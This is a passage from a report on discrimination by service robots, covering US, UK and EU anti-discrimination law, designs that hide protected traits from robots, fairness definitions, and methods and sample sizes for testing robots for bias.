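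Section 1981, the federal law on race discrimination in contracts, covers only purposeful discrimination, so it can't be used to challenge a neutral rule with unintended discriminatory effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, including many transport agencies that might hire a robotaxi company. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI prohibited practices with discriminatory effects. Individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which left enforcement to the agencies that issued them.

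Federal agencies are now giving up disparate impact liability. On 23 April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on 11 June 2026. The Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

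Employment law still has disparate impact liability because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. But in June 2026, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the federal government on law, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been interpreting Title VII unconstitutionally. The office would let an employer justify a practice by showing that it is rational, convenient or helpful, and would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. If courts took the same approach to services, disparate impact law would rarely apply to robots. A speech recogniser trained on too few accents can produce a large disparity without suggesting that anyone meant to discriminate.

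The opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private individuals or under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Former EEOC leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The article's summary does not name the guidelines, but they are apparently the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

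New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction. Its rules took effect on 15 December 2025, five days after the Justice Department's change, and expressly cover public accommodations. Several provisions matter for robots:

- A claimant can challenge a policy before it takes effect, once the business has approved or announced it. A delivery company's published map might qualify.
- A claimant needs empirical evidence, such as service rates by group. Anecdotes can support a claim but cannot establish it alone.
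- A business that relies on another company's system must take reasonable steps to ensure that the system complies. A hotel therefore could not simply blame the manufacturer of its robot.

The rules cover automated tools only in employment. One of their examples is face analysis software that was tested mainly on white people without disabilities and may work less well for others. The rules adopt the Uniform Guidelines for employment and contracting but not for public accommodations, so the four-fifths rule has no formal role in a claim about a hotel robot.

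Laws elsewhere vary. California's Unruh Act covers nearly every business but generally requires intentional discrimination. Disability is an exception, because any violation of the ADA, even an unintentional one, also violates the Unruh Act. The District of Columbia's human rights law covers practices with a discriminatory effect. As of December 2026, customers harmed by a neutral robot rule that disadvantages their race have no dependable federal claim and must look first to state or city law.

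### The dispute over effects liability

Supporters of disparate impact claims argue that people can lose a service unfairly even if nobody wanted them to. In *Griggs*, which established disparate impact, the court targeted "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barriers to employment, whatever the employer's motive. The argument is particularly strong for robots. A detector that misses dark-skinned customers because of its training images has no motive, and the operator can measure and correct the problem far more easily than the customer can. Disparate impact claims can also expose intentional discrimination that a business has hidden behind a neutral rule.

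Critics reply that nearly every practice affects some group more than another, so a business may feel pressure to equalise its results by race. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Department of Justice adds that organisations may not know about a disparity until they pay for an investigation, which then pushes them to consider race.

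The three-step test is meant to answer this objection, because a disparity alone does not make a business liable. Some pressure remains, since a cautious business may choose to equalize its results rather than spend years defending a justified practice in court.

How much the *Ricci* problem matters depends on what the robot does. Improving a detector so that it finds dark-skinned pedestrians more reliably disadvantages no one else, but moving one hotel guest forward in a luggage queue moves another back. If a hotel changed its queue because too many white guests were going first, a white guest could argue that race had motivated the change. Serving guests in order of arrival has an obvious purpose unrelated to race, so a hotel that did this from the start would face less risk from either kind of claim.

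### Disability and the ADA's ban on screening criteria

These constitutional objections have little force in disability law, which often requires businesses to take disability into account. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), a case under an earlier disability statute, the Supreme Court observed that disability discrimination most often results from thoughtlessness and indifference rather than hostility. A law that required proof of intent would therefore fail to cover much of this discrimination.

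The ADA forbids unnecessary eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people. The government's usual example is a shop that accepts only a driving licence as identification from customers paying by cheque, which excludes blind people and others who cannot drive. A delivery robot that released food only to customers who spoke a code aloud would raise the same problem. The claimant would not need to compare thousands of deliveries, because some people clearly cannot speak the code.

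A business can keep a criterion that is necessary for the service. It may also impose safety requirements if they are based on actual risks and not on assumptions about disabled people. A robotaxi company might refuse a passenger who could not leave the car without help in an emergency, but it would have to show that the danger was real and that remote staff could not deal with it.

The ban applies less clearly to the hotel's luggage rule. The hotel could argue that answering first determines only a guest's place in the queue, not eligibility for help. The guest could then rely on a broader provision that forbids "standards or criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect on disabled people. The Justice Department deleted similar words from its Title VI regulations, but the ADA's wording is in the statute itself, so only Congress can remove it.

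### Reasonable modification and ride-hailing

The ADA requires businesses to make reasonable modifications, but a business can refuse a change that would fundamentally alter what it offers. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a professional golf tour had to let a player with a circulatory disorder ride in a cart, because walking was not essential to the game.

This duty can extend to equipment. In *Karczewski v. DCH Mission Valley* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let a claim proceed against a car dealership that refused to fit temporary hand controls for a test drive. Asking a hotel to give its robot a longer listening time or a touch-screen option seems modest by comparison. A separate ADA duty requires businesses to communicate effectively with people who have hearing, vision or speech disabilities, unless the necessary aid would be an undue burden. A deaf guest can also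 rely on this duty to demand that the robot show its question in writing on the screen.

The guest usually has to ask for a modification, which is a practical problem if the robot takes requests only by speech. The hotel therefore needs another way for guests to ask, such as a form at booking or a member of staff.

Ride-hailing cases show which requests tend to succeed. Uber charged passengers who took more than a few minutes to reach the car a fee, including people whose disability slowed them down. Like the hotel robot's rule, the fee depended on speed and applied to everyone. The Justice Department sued, and Uber settled after the court refused to dismiss the case. According to the Congressional Research Service, passengers can now avoid the fee by certifying that they or a frequent companion need more time, and more than 65,000 users received several million dollars in total.

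Wheelchair users who need a vehicle with a ramp have had less success. Uber and Lyft offered such vehicles mostly where local rules required or rewarded them, or where a partner subsidised the service. Passengers elsewhere asked the companies to change their policies, including an Uber rule against vehicles with aftermarket modifications, which kept many converted vans off the app. Judges accepted early in the litigation that the ADA might require such changes, and some cases settled. But the companies won the three cases that went to trial. The courts concluded that none of the proposed changes was likely to produce a meaningful service and that any improvement would not justify the cost.

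One of the courts also rejected a proposal that Lyft try different measures and see what worked, holding that the passengers had to propose "concrete" modifications and not an "iterative process". The Congressional Research Service warns that this requirement may be hard to meet when a technology is new and nobody has yet found a workable solution. It should be easier to meet for robot software, because a claimant can ask for a specific change, such as five more seconds of listening time.

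Winning a policy change does not guarantee that a company will carry it out. The National Federation of the Blind sued Uber in 2014 over drivers who refused guide dogs, and a 2016 settlement required Uber to remind drivers of their duty and remove those who knowingly refused. When monitoring ended in 2020, the court found that Uber had substantially complied but had reduced the number of incidents "only slightly". The Justice Department is now suing Uber over allegations that include similar refusals. A company could apply a new rule to every car in a driverless fleet at once, but software cannot get a heavy power wheelchair into a car without a ramp. The same problem arises in Nevada, where state rules let a robotaxi company refer passengers with such wheelchairs elsewhere.

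### Indirect discrimination and reasonable adjustment in Europe

The UK's Equality Act allows customers to bring indirect discrimination claims against service providers generally, so they do not face the uncertainty that exists under Title II. A claimant must personally suffer the same disadvantage as the group, and the business must then prove that its practice is proportionate.

Under the proportionality test, a court asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the practice serves it, whether a less harmful practice would achieve it, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. In the US, the claimant normally has to prove that a better alternative exists. In the UK, the hotel would have to show that it could not reasonably have used a longer pause or order of arrival. British courts also do not accept cost alone as a sufficient justification.

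*Essop v Home Office* (2017) makes it easier to challenge software that nobody fully understands. Ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test much less often than white candidates, and no one knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. A guest could likewise show that people with a certain accent wait longer for a robot to serve them, without identifying the fault in the speech model. The employer could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up.

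The EU directives on race and sex also cover indirect discrimination in services. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the EU Court of Justice considered an electricity company that placed meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, although it normally placed them at 1.7 metres. The company said that residents had tampered with meters. The Court held that even if this reason was neutral, the national court had to consider whether other measures would prevent tampering and whether the harm, including the stigma for the whole district, was excessive. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and could bring the claim even though she was not Roma. If a company withdrew delivery robots from a Roma district after thefts, a court could apply the same tests, and residents who are not Roma could also bring claims.

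Disabled customers in the UK can also rely on the duty to make reasonable adjustments, which applies when a practice puts disabled people at more than a minor disadvantage. Service providers owe this duty in advance to disabled people in general, so a hotel should think about guests who stammer before any of them arrive. The hotel cannot charge the guest for the adjustment, but it does not have to change the fundamental nature of its service.

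The duty has limits when the barrier is another customer. In *FirstGroup v Paulley* (2017), a wheelchair user could not board a bus because a woman with a pushchair would not leave the wheelchair space. The UK Supreme Court held that the bus company should have done more than ask her to move. A driver who thought her refusal unreasonable should have put more pressure on her, perhaps by stopping the bus for a few minutes, but the company did not have to force her off. A company running driverless buses would need another way to judge whether a refusal was reasonable and to press the passenger to move.

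## Designs that hide protected characteristics from the robot

In an attribute-blind design, the robot makes decisions without access to people's protected characteristics. If a hotel robot's planner has no information about guests' religion, it cannot send Muslim guests to the back of the queue because they are labelled as Muslim. This approach works badly for disability, because a robot must recognise a wheelchair to make room for it.

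Engineers can hide a characteristic at several stages, and each method leaves some information behind.

| Method | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera or lidar instead of a colour camera | Skin colour | Body shape, height, gait, mobility aids |
| Blurred or low-resolution images | Facial detail | Colour, rough outline, surroundings |
| Speech turned into text before it reaches the planner | Accent and pitch | Dialect, word choice, recognition errors |
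| Prompts without names or identity labels | Stated traits | Proxies in the rest of the description |
| Queue order instead of the planner's choice | Preferences between guests | Errors about who arrived first |

### Cameras that record less

A depth camera measures how far away each point is and records no colour, so a robot with only a depth camera could not react to a person's skin tone. This would prevent some errors, such as one reported in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026), which compared videos of the same movement in which only the person's skin tone changed. The action recognition software labelled the lighter-skinned person as "cartwheeling" and the darker-skinned person as performing "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art.

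Body shape and movement can still reveal a person's gender and identity. For *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 people walking through a laboratory past eight types of sensor. Recognition software could reliably infer their gender from depth, infrared and lidar recordings. Within a single session, it could also identify individuals with over 99% accuracy from every type of sensor except radar, but it did much worse across sessions. It could rarely guess age better than chance, though all the participants were between 18 and 34. A hotel would not train software to find these traits, as the researchers did, but a planner that learns from such recordings could still learn to infer gender without being trained to. Londoño and colleagues give a similar warning about robots that imitate human walking.

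*Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 62 people, 77% of whom said ordinary colour images could violate privacy. Respondents preferred a camera that captures little detail to one that takes a sharp picture and then blurs it. For stronger protection, they tended to choose images of 16 × 16 pixels or smaller. In a second survey, of 149 people, respondents wanted lower resolution as the robot came closer.

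These respondents were judging privacy, which is a different goal from preventing discrimination. A 16 × 16 colour picture of a face may hide who the person is but still show that they have dark skin. Software that replaces faces with artificial ones has a similar weakness. *FairDeFace* (2025) found that a classifier gave the same gender before and after replacement in 77% to 84% of cases, and the same race in about half.

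Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured how much has to go before a picture stops revealing gender. They trained classifiers on altered photographs and scored them on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect:

| What the classifier received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Only the person's outline | 74.8% |
| The photograph with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
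| The whole photograph in grey at 28 × 28 pixels | 51.9% |

The background revealed gender partly because many photographs of men showed sports fields. That clue would mostly disappear in a hotel lobby, where every guest has the same background. Heavy blurring in grey hid gender almost completely, but a robot with such poor images would probably miss a white cane. Huang and colleagues also note that low resolution can make navigation worse.

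### Voices, prompts and queues

Many robots turn speech into text before the planner receives it, which discards the speaker's accent. Some newer models process the sound directly. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, put the same questions to three of these models in artificial voices with six English accents. Raters who did not know the accent found the answers to Eastern European voices less helpful than the answers to American ones. The study used only two voices per accent, so something else about those voices may have caused the difference.

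When the researchers asked the models to name the accent, the models were right 19.4% of the time, against 16.7% for random guessing. A model can therefore respond to an accent that it cannot name, so asking a robot's model where a guest comes from is a poor way to check whether the robot's design hides that information from the model.

Going back to text would remove the speaker's accent, but the speech software might again mishear some accents more than others. The text would also still show the speaker's dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that language models applied negative stereotypes to speakers of African American English, although the text never mentioned race.

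Engineers can also delete names and identity labels from the prompt. How well this works depends on the trait. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of anonymised German résumés written by AI, classifiers could still recover gender but did little better than chance on ethnicity. Engineers can also tell the planner not to guess people's traits. *DAIQ* (2025) reports that such an instruction substantially reduced how often language models inferred these traits from neutral questions. Neither step helps much if the planner also receives the camera image, as vision-language-action models do.

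The most thorough change is to have the robot serve guests in order of arrival instead of letting the model choose. Bias in the model's choices then can't affect the order, but the robot still has to detect who arrived first. Suppose two guests walk in at the same moment and the robot serves them in the order its tracker confirms them. With the same tracker and detection rates (90% and 80%) as in the earlier example of independent frames, it confirms the better-detected guest first 42% of the time, the other guest first 18% of the time, and both in the same frame 40% of the time. If it breaks ties at random, the better-detected guest is served first in 62% of cases, although the average difference in detection time is only a tenth of a second.

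This problem is easy to fix. If the other guest had arrived a full second earlier, the robot would get the order wrong only about 1% of the time, so it could treat arrivals within a second or two of each other as a tie and choose at random.

### Why leaving out a trait guarantees so little

Computer scientists call the idea of ignoring protected characteristics "fairness through blindness" or "fairness through unawareness". Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, set out a different standard, under which similar people should receive similar treatment. Let M(x) be the probabilities of each outcome for person x, and let d(x, y) measure how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, from 0 to 1. The standard requires

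D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

where D is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If the only outcomes are prompt help and a long wait, D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of prompt help. Statistical parity, the same idea as demographic parity in the rescue-drone example, is a separate standard that requires equal rates for every group.

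A robot with no information about a trait can fail both. Suppose a hotel robot has no data on nationality but favours guests with a loyalty card, giving prompt help to 90% of cardholders and 50% of other guests. All the guests have the same amount of luggage.

| | Cardholders | Without a card | Helped promptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 local guests | 80 | 20 | 82 |
| 100 foreign guests | 20 | 80 | 58 |

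Two guests who arrive together with the same bags have the same claim to help, so d is 0. But if only one has a card, their chances of being helped differ by 0.4, which breaks the first standard even when both guests are local. The robot also helps 82% of local guests and 58% of foreign ones, which breaks the second standard.

In this example the hotel could solve both problems by ignoring the card. Dwork and colleagues point out that giving everyone the same chances always satisfies their standard, so a coin toss between the two guests would meet it. Deciding what d should measure is harder. Two guests with identical suitcases are not in the same position if one walks with a cane, so whoever defines similarity has to take disability into account. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might provide the measure, and argue that it should be public.

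Some developers try to equalise results between groups by using the protected characteristic during training but withholding it when the system makes decisions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) tested this method on invented hiring data. Past employers had considered only experience, and had hired more men because men had more experience on average. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job, but women had longer hair on average. The method nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

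The same thing happened with real university applications to which the researchers had added bias against women. Of 43 applicants whom the method newly rejected, five were women, the group it was supposed to help. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with full knowledge of the data, separate cut-offs for each group would reach the same rates at least as accurately. But a hotel that sorted its guests by race in this way could face a claim of disparate treatment.

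If the remaining data completely reveal a protected trait, a model that isn't given the trait can still do anything it could do if it were. Lipton and colleagues show this by replacing the missing trait with a calculation that recovers it from the other inputs. The titles "Mr" and "Mrs" reveal sex almost completely, so a planner that receives them can do nearly anything it could do with a field for sex.

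Hiding protected characteristics from a robot also does not prevent errors that occur without the robot classifying people by those characteristics. The detectors that missed children more often than adults did so without classifying anyone as a child, and fixing them requires test data that includes people's ages.

### When the robot needs to recognise a disability

Hiding a disability from a robot can itself lead to discrimination. A robot that cannot distinguish a wheelchair from a luggage trolley cannot leave extra room specifically for the wheelchair. Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, nine of whom doubted that pavement robots could navigate around them properly. Several said they would feel reassured if the robot showed that it had recognised their disability and adapted its path. But participants also doubted that it could cope with the variety of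 mobility aids and the ways people use them.

Guide dogs raise a similar problem. The ADA National Network's *What is a service animal?* explains that US businesses must change a no-pets rule to admit service animals, with limited exceptions. A lobby robot that reports every dog to security would therefore cause trouble for blind guests with guide dogs. Programming it to look for a vest or special harness would not solve this, because the law does not require service animals to wear one.

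A robot can infer a person's need, ask about it, or let the person declare it. Inference is the only practical option when there is no time to talk, such as when a wheelchair user approaches a kerb ramp. It fails for disabilities that have no visible sign, and detectors still often mistake cane users for other pedestrians. The robot can limit the harm by inferring only what affects its next movement, such as someone's need for a metre of clear pavement, rather than a diagnosis. Sometimes it can avoid inference, for example by keeping ramps clear for everyone.

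Asking is more accurate but takes time, and a robot that questions only people who look disabled singles them out. It could instead ask every guest, aloud and on a screen, whether they would like help or more time. US law limits what staff may ask about a dog. If the dog's role is not obvious, staff may ask whether the person needs it because of a disability and what task it performs, according to *Americans with Disabilities Act Questions and Answers*. They may not ask about the disability itself. A hotel would be wise to program its robot with the same limits.

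When people can declare a need in advance, on a booking form or in an app, they decide whether to disclose it. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Participants usually described what they needed and mentioned a diagnosis only for medical questions or when they expected it to help. When the assistant stored this information, they did not have to repeat themselves, but it also came up in conversations where it did not belong. They wanted to control where the assistant used the information, who could access it and how long it was kept.

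A hotel could follow the same approach by storing the instruction "allow ten more seconds for an answer" for one stay only, without recording that the guest stammers. This would not help a bystander, who has no booking and may never have heard of the company. For delivery robots, cautious defaults and inference therefore matter more than what people declare in advance.

### Ng's proposal for announced priority rules

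Sometimes a robot has to help one person before another, and reasonable people disagree about who should go first. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes that the organisation running the robot approve a short list of priority rules, such as helping people with urgent needs first, following queue order, or giving extra weight to vulnerable people. Authorised staff would choose one rule for a particular place and time. The robot would announce the rule when it made someone wait, and that person could contest the decision.

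Ng gives the example of a guide robot in a busy station concourse. A tourist wants directions, and a distressed person has lost a wallet. Staff have chosen the urgency rule, so the robot helps the distressed person and tells the tourist, "Priority mode: urgent needs first". The tourist can object by speaking, pressing a button or contacting an operator. The robot then gives a brief explanation and may pass the complaint to staff, but the tourist cannot change the rule. The robot logs the rule, the delay and the complaint for review.

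Ng acknowledges that the proposal is untested and suggests experiments comparing a robot that stays silent about its rule, one that announces it, and one that also accepts complaints. Ng also warns that some people may find the complaint process harder to use than others do. For instance, a robot that misheard someone because of their accent could also mishear their spoken objection.

Announcing a rule also does not show that the robot applied it fairly. If a language model decides whose need is urgent, it could favour some groups, and the announcement would still sound correct. Queue order leaves much less room for this. The robot can follow the rule for vulnerable people, however, only if it has information about age or disability.

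### The EU's limits on biometric categorisation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals and infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data include facial images and information about how a person moves. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

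The ban would clearly cover a hotel robot that estimated guests' race from their faces to decide whom to serve first. But a name on a booking is not biometric data, and a headscarf probably isn't either, so a planner could infer religion from them without breaching this rule. The Act also defines these systems by their purpose, so if a general image model happens to call a guest "Nigerian" while describing the lobby, the hotel could argue that it never used the model to categorise people by race.

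The ban does not cover inferring sex, age or disability from biometric data. The Act treats systems meant to infer these or any other protected characteristic outside the ban as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Recognising a wheelchair is probably outside both rules, because a wheelchair is an object. Inferring an impairment from the way someone walks is more likely to count as high-risk. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully obtained biometric data, which matters to developers who need such labels to test their detectors.

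### Commands to judge character from appearance

An operator can also have the robot refuse certain commands, such as "follow the criminal" or "bring this to the most honest guest". A picture doesn't show who is a criminal or who is honest, as Hundt and colleagues argued about their photographs of faces, so the customer loses no legitimate service when the robot refuses. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tests for bias with a similar question, asking image-language models whether the person in a picture is polite and comparing the answers across ten skin tones.

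The rule should cover judgements of character without blocking every mention of appearance. "Give the coat to the man in the red jacket" identifies someone by a visible fact, and "help the guest in the wheelchair" may be exactly what disability law requires. A robot told to "take this to the doctor" can ask for the doctor's name. A security robot can respond to someone forcing a door, because that is conduct, but should not act on an instruction to watch people who "look suspicious".

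Limiting the robot to a fixed set of tasks is safer than trying to recognise every improper request. A list of forbidden words would not be enough, because a manager can replace "criminal" with "someone who doesn't belong here". Azeem and colleagues similarly suggest that if developers cannot show that a robot accepting any spoken command is safe, they could validate it for a specific setting instead. If a luggage robot accepts only a room number and a request for more time, no one can ask it to judge a guest's character.

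## Testing robots for discrimination

A robot may treat people differently even when its design hides their traits. Testers can check for this by changing a trait in the planner's input, running simulations with varied people, analysing the robot's operating logs, or sending matched customers to the real robot. These methods test different parts of the robot, so it can pass one test and fail another.

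### Changing only the trait in the planner's input

A tester records the planner's choice, changes one label and runs the prompt again, then repeats both runs with the guests in the opposite order. Azeem and colleagues applied this method to the hotel luggage prompt.

The number of comparisons grows quickly when labels are combined. The 12 ethnic labels in the study form 66 pairs, but combining them with its nine gender labels gives 108 descriptions and 5,778 pairs. To summarise results across many labels, Azeem and colleagues calculated how evenly each harmful output was spread among them. The score is 100% if every label is equally likely to lead to the output, and close to 0% if only one label does. But a model that rated everyone a high security risk would also score 100%, so testers also need to report how often the harmful output occurs.

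The test isolates the effect of the label and is cheap, because it can be run thousands of times without a lobby or volunteers. Prompts recorded in a real lobby are better than invented ones because they include the guests' luggage, distance and order of arrival. The test can't show whether the robot detects a guest, understands their speech or keeps a greater distance from them than from other guests.

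### Simulation with varied people

A simulation can test nearly all of the robot's software together. The tester builds a digital lobby or street, adds a simulated person, and feeds artificial camera and lidar data to the software. After recording the robot's path, distance and waiting time, the tester resets the scene and changes the person's skin tone, height or mobility aid. The tester then repeats the comparison with different lighting, clothing and crowds.

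Simulation lets a tester have a child run out from between parked cars thousands of times without danger. But a tester who does 10,000 runs with one digital wheelchair learns little about other wheelchairs. Pathiraja and colleagues' driving simulator had the same weakness with skin tone. People can also be easier or harder to detect in artificial images than in real ones. Before relying on a simulation, testers should therefore check that the detector misses simulated and real people at similar rates.

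### Operating logs

To analyse a robot's logs, an analyst first defines an encounter, such as a guest coming within five metres of the robot. Reviewers then watch a sample of the raw video and add the people the robot missed. The analyst matches encounters with information about the guests, for example from a voluntary survey, and compares how the robot treated guests who made similar requests at the same hour.

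Logs cover real customers and can include events too rare or dangerous to stage. They are weaker evidence of cause than staged tests, because customers differ in many ways that the analyst can't measure. Logs also leave out people who have stopped using the service. If a deaf hotel guest gives up on the robot after one bad experience, the log contains only one failure, even though the guest goes without help for the rest of the week.

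### A paired test of the hotel robot

In a paired test, people who are alike except for one protected characteristic request the same service. Investigators have long used this method to detect discrimination in housing, and researchers used a version of it in the Seattle and Boston ride-hailing experiments.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the luggage robot treats guests with a foreign accent worse. The tester recruits 20 pairs of people. In each pair, one person has a local accent and the other a foreign one, but they are similar in age, sex, height and build. They wear similar clothes, carry identical suitcases, have the same type of booking and say the same scripted sentence. The tester uses many pairs because, with only one, a difference in treatment could be due to one person's quiet voice rather than their accent.

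Each pair makes ten visits together and ten visits separately. On joint visits, both people enter at the same moment, and a coin toss decides who stands on the left. On separate visits, they arrive within the same half-hour, and a coin toss decides who goes first. Position has to be random because people's positions predicted how much attention they received in the experiment with the robot Ameca. A few extra pairs in which both people have a local accent would show how much results vary between individuals even when their accents don't differ.

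| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Who goes first | Which person's bags the robot takes first on a joint visit |
| Wait | Seconds from entering the lobby until the robot stops within reach |
| Distance | Gap between robot and guest, read from floor markings on video |
| Refusal | The robot leaves, or does not respond within five minutes |
| Errors | Wrong room, repeated question or wrong form of address |

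The tester should choose one main outcome before starting. Otherwise, with five outcomes, one may differ by chance and become the headline.

The analysis compares the two people within each pair. Suppose that on 200 pairs of separate visits, the robot helps both people within two minutes 150 times, only the person with the local accent 30 times, only the person with the foreign accent 10 times, and neither 10 times. The success rates are 90% and 80%. Only the 40 cases in which the results differ provide evidence of a gap:

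z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

This is stronger evidence than the z of 2.8 the tester would get by ignoring the pairing. However, the calculation treats all 200 results as independent, and each pair of people contributed ten of them. With m visits per pair and a correlation of ρ between their results, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many visits for the same precision. If ρ is 0.05, that is 1.45 times as many, and z falls to 2.6. The disparity is still unlikely to be due to chance.

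Testers can vary some traits without using a second person. The same woman can visit with and without a headscarf, which comes close to changing only one thing. Disability is harder to vary this way. An actor imitating a stammer may pause in the wrong places, so the test should use people who stammer.

Nobody should test collisions on people. Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, uses adult-sized and child-sized dummies to test automatic braking. Testers could do the same with delivery robots and add a dummy in a wheelchair. Dummies can repeat a movement exactly, but they can't show how the robot responds to speech or to someone who hesitates.

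### Sample sizes

A small test can easily miss a real disparity. The usual convention is to run enough trials for an 80% chance of detecting the disparity (80% power) while limiting the risk of a false alarm to 5%. If the true rates for two groups are p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of trials needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

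| Difference to detect | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| 90% against 80% success | About 200 |
| 90% against 85% success | About 680 |
| 1% against 2% failure | About 2,300 |
| 1 against 2 injuries per 10,000 encounters | About 235,000 |
| 1 against 2 injuries per 100,000 encounters | About 2.4 million |

These numbers assume independent trials and separate groups, and good matching reduces them. With results like those in the hotel example, about 155 pairs of visits would be enough to detect the gap between 90% and 80%, before allowing for repeated visits by the same people.

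The joint visits need a different calculation because the robot can favour only one tester in each. If it favours the local accent 70% of the time, about 47 joint visits are enough to distinguish this from an even split. A 60% preference requires about 194 visits, and a 55% preference about 780.

No hotel or city could stage enough encounters to compare rates of rare injuries, so the data could only come from the logs of a large fleet. Waymo gives about 51,000 rides a day in California. If one ride in 100 involved a close encounter with a wheelchair user, that would be about 510 encounters a day. Waymo's cars meet far more people on foot, so the two groups would not need to be the same size, and about 1.6 million encounters with wheelchair users would be enough to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 injuries per 100,000 encounters. Collecting that many would still take more than eight years.

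Injuries are rare, so testers have to use more frequent events, such as hard braking or passing within half a metre of someone. These are useful substitutes, but equal numbers of near misses do not guarantee equal numbers of injuries, because an older person may break a hip in a bump that would only bruise someone younger.

A small test without injuries also proves little about a robot's safety. If a robot injures nobody in 3,000 encounters, its true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

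Testing combinations of traits takes more trials. Hundt and colleagues compared 28 pairs of groups. If a tester checked every pair at the 5% level, there would be roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm, even if the robot treated all the groups alike. To guard against this, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This roughly doubles the number of trials needed to detect a gap between 90% and 80%, to 400 per group, or 3,200 across the eight groups.

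Testing whether one trait changes the effect of another also takes many trials. Detecting a ten-point gap between disabled and non-disabled guests takes about 400 trials in total, while detecting that the gap is ten points wider for women than for men takes about 1,600. A practical test would screen many combinations of traits in the planner and in simulation, then use live participants for the few that look worst.

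### The identity safety assessment

Hundt and colleagues propose an "identity safety assessment" based on the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention. In this model, each safety check is like a slice of cheese with holes, and stacking several slices makes a hazard less likely to pass through them all. If a check finds a problem, the developers must assume the whole system is unsafe. They must pause, find the cause, correct it and test further, or abandon the project. A robot that discriminates in simulation does not go on to physical tests, even if its average results elsewhere are good.

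Passing a test does not prove that a robot is safe. Hundt and colleagues warn that a model with no significant differences in their experiment would not necessarily be ready to deploy, because there is always another group or situation that nobody has tested. They suggest limiting the robot to a range of actions small enough to audit, and leave a comprehensive assessment method to future work.

Azeem and colleagues tested four chatbots as they stood in December 2023 and failed any that accepted even one of 31 harmful tasks. They compared this rule to the way engineers treat a critical fault in a new aircraft. All four chatbots failed, including Microsoft's Copilot, which accepted only one task, taking away people's mobility aids. A chatbot that refused all 31 might still accept up to 9% of similar requests, at 95% confidence.

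The chatbot test also counted any refusal as safe, even when the task was harmless. That makes sense when the aim is to prevent dangerous acts, but refusing a customer can be discrimination, so a test of a service robot has to count wrongful refusals as failures too.

A more serious problem is that Hundt and colleagues fail a robot for any statistically significant difference between groups, so the result depends heavily on the number of trials. With a million trials per group, a robot that succeeded 90% of the time with one group and 89.9% with another would probably fail. With 50 trials per group, a robot with rates of 90% and 80% would have about a 70% chance of passing, so a manufacturer could improve its robot's chances by running a smaller test.

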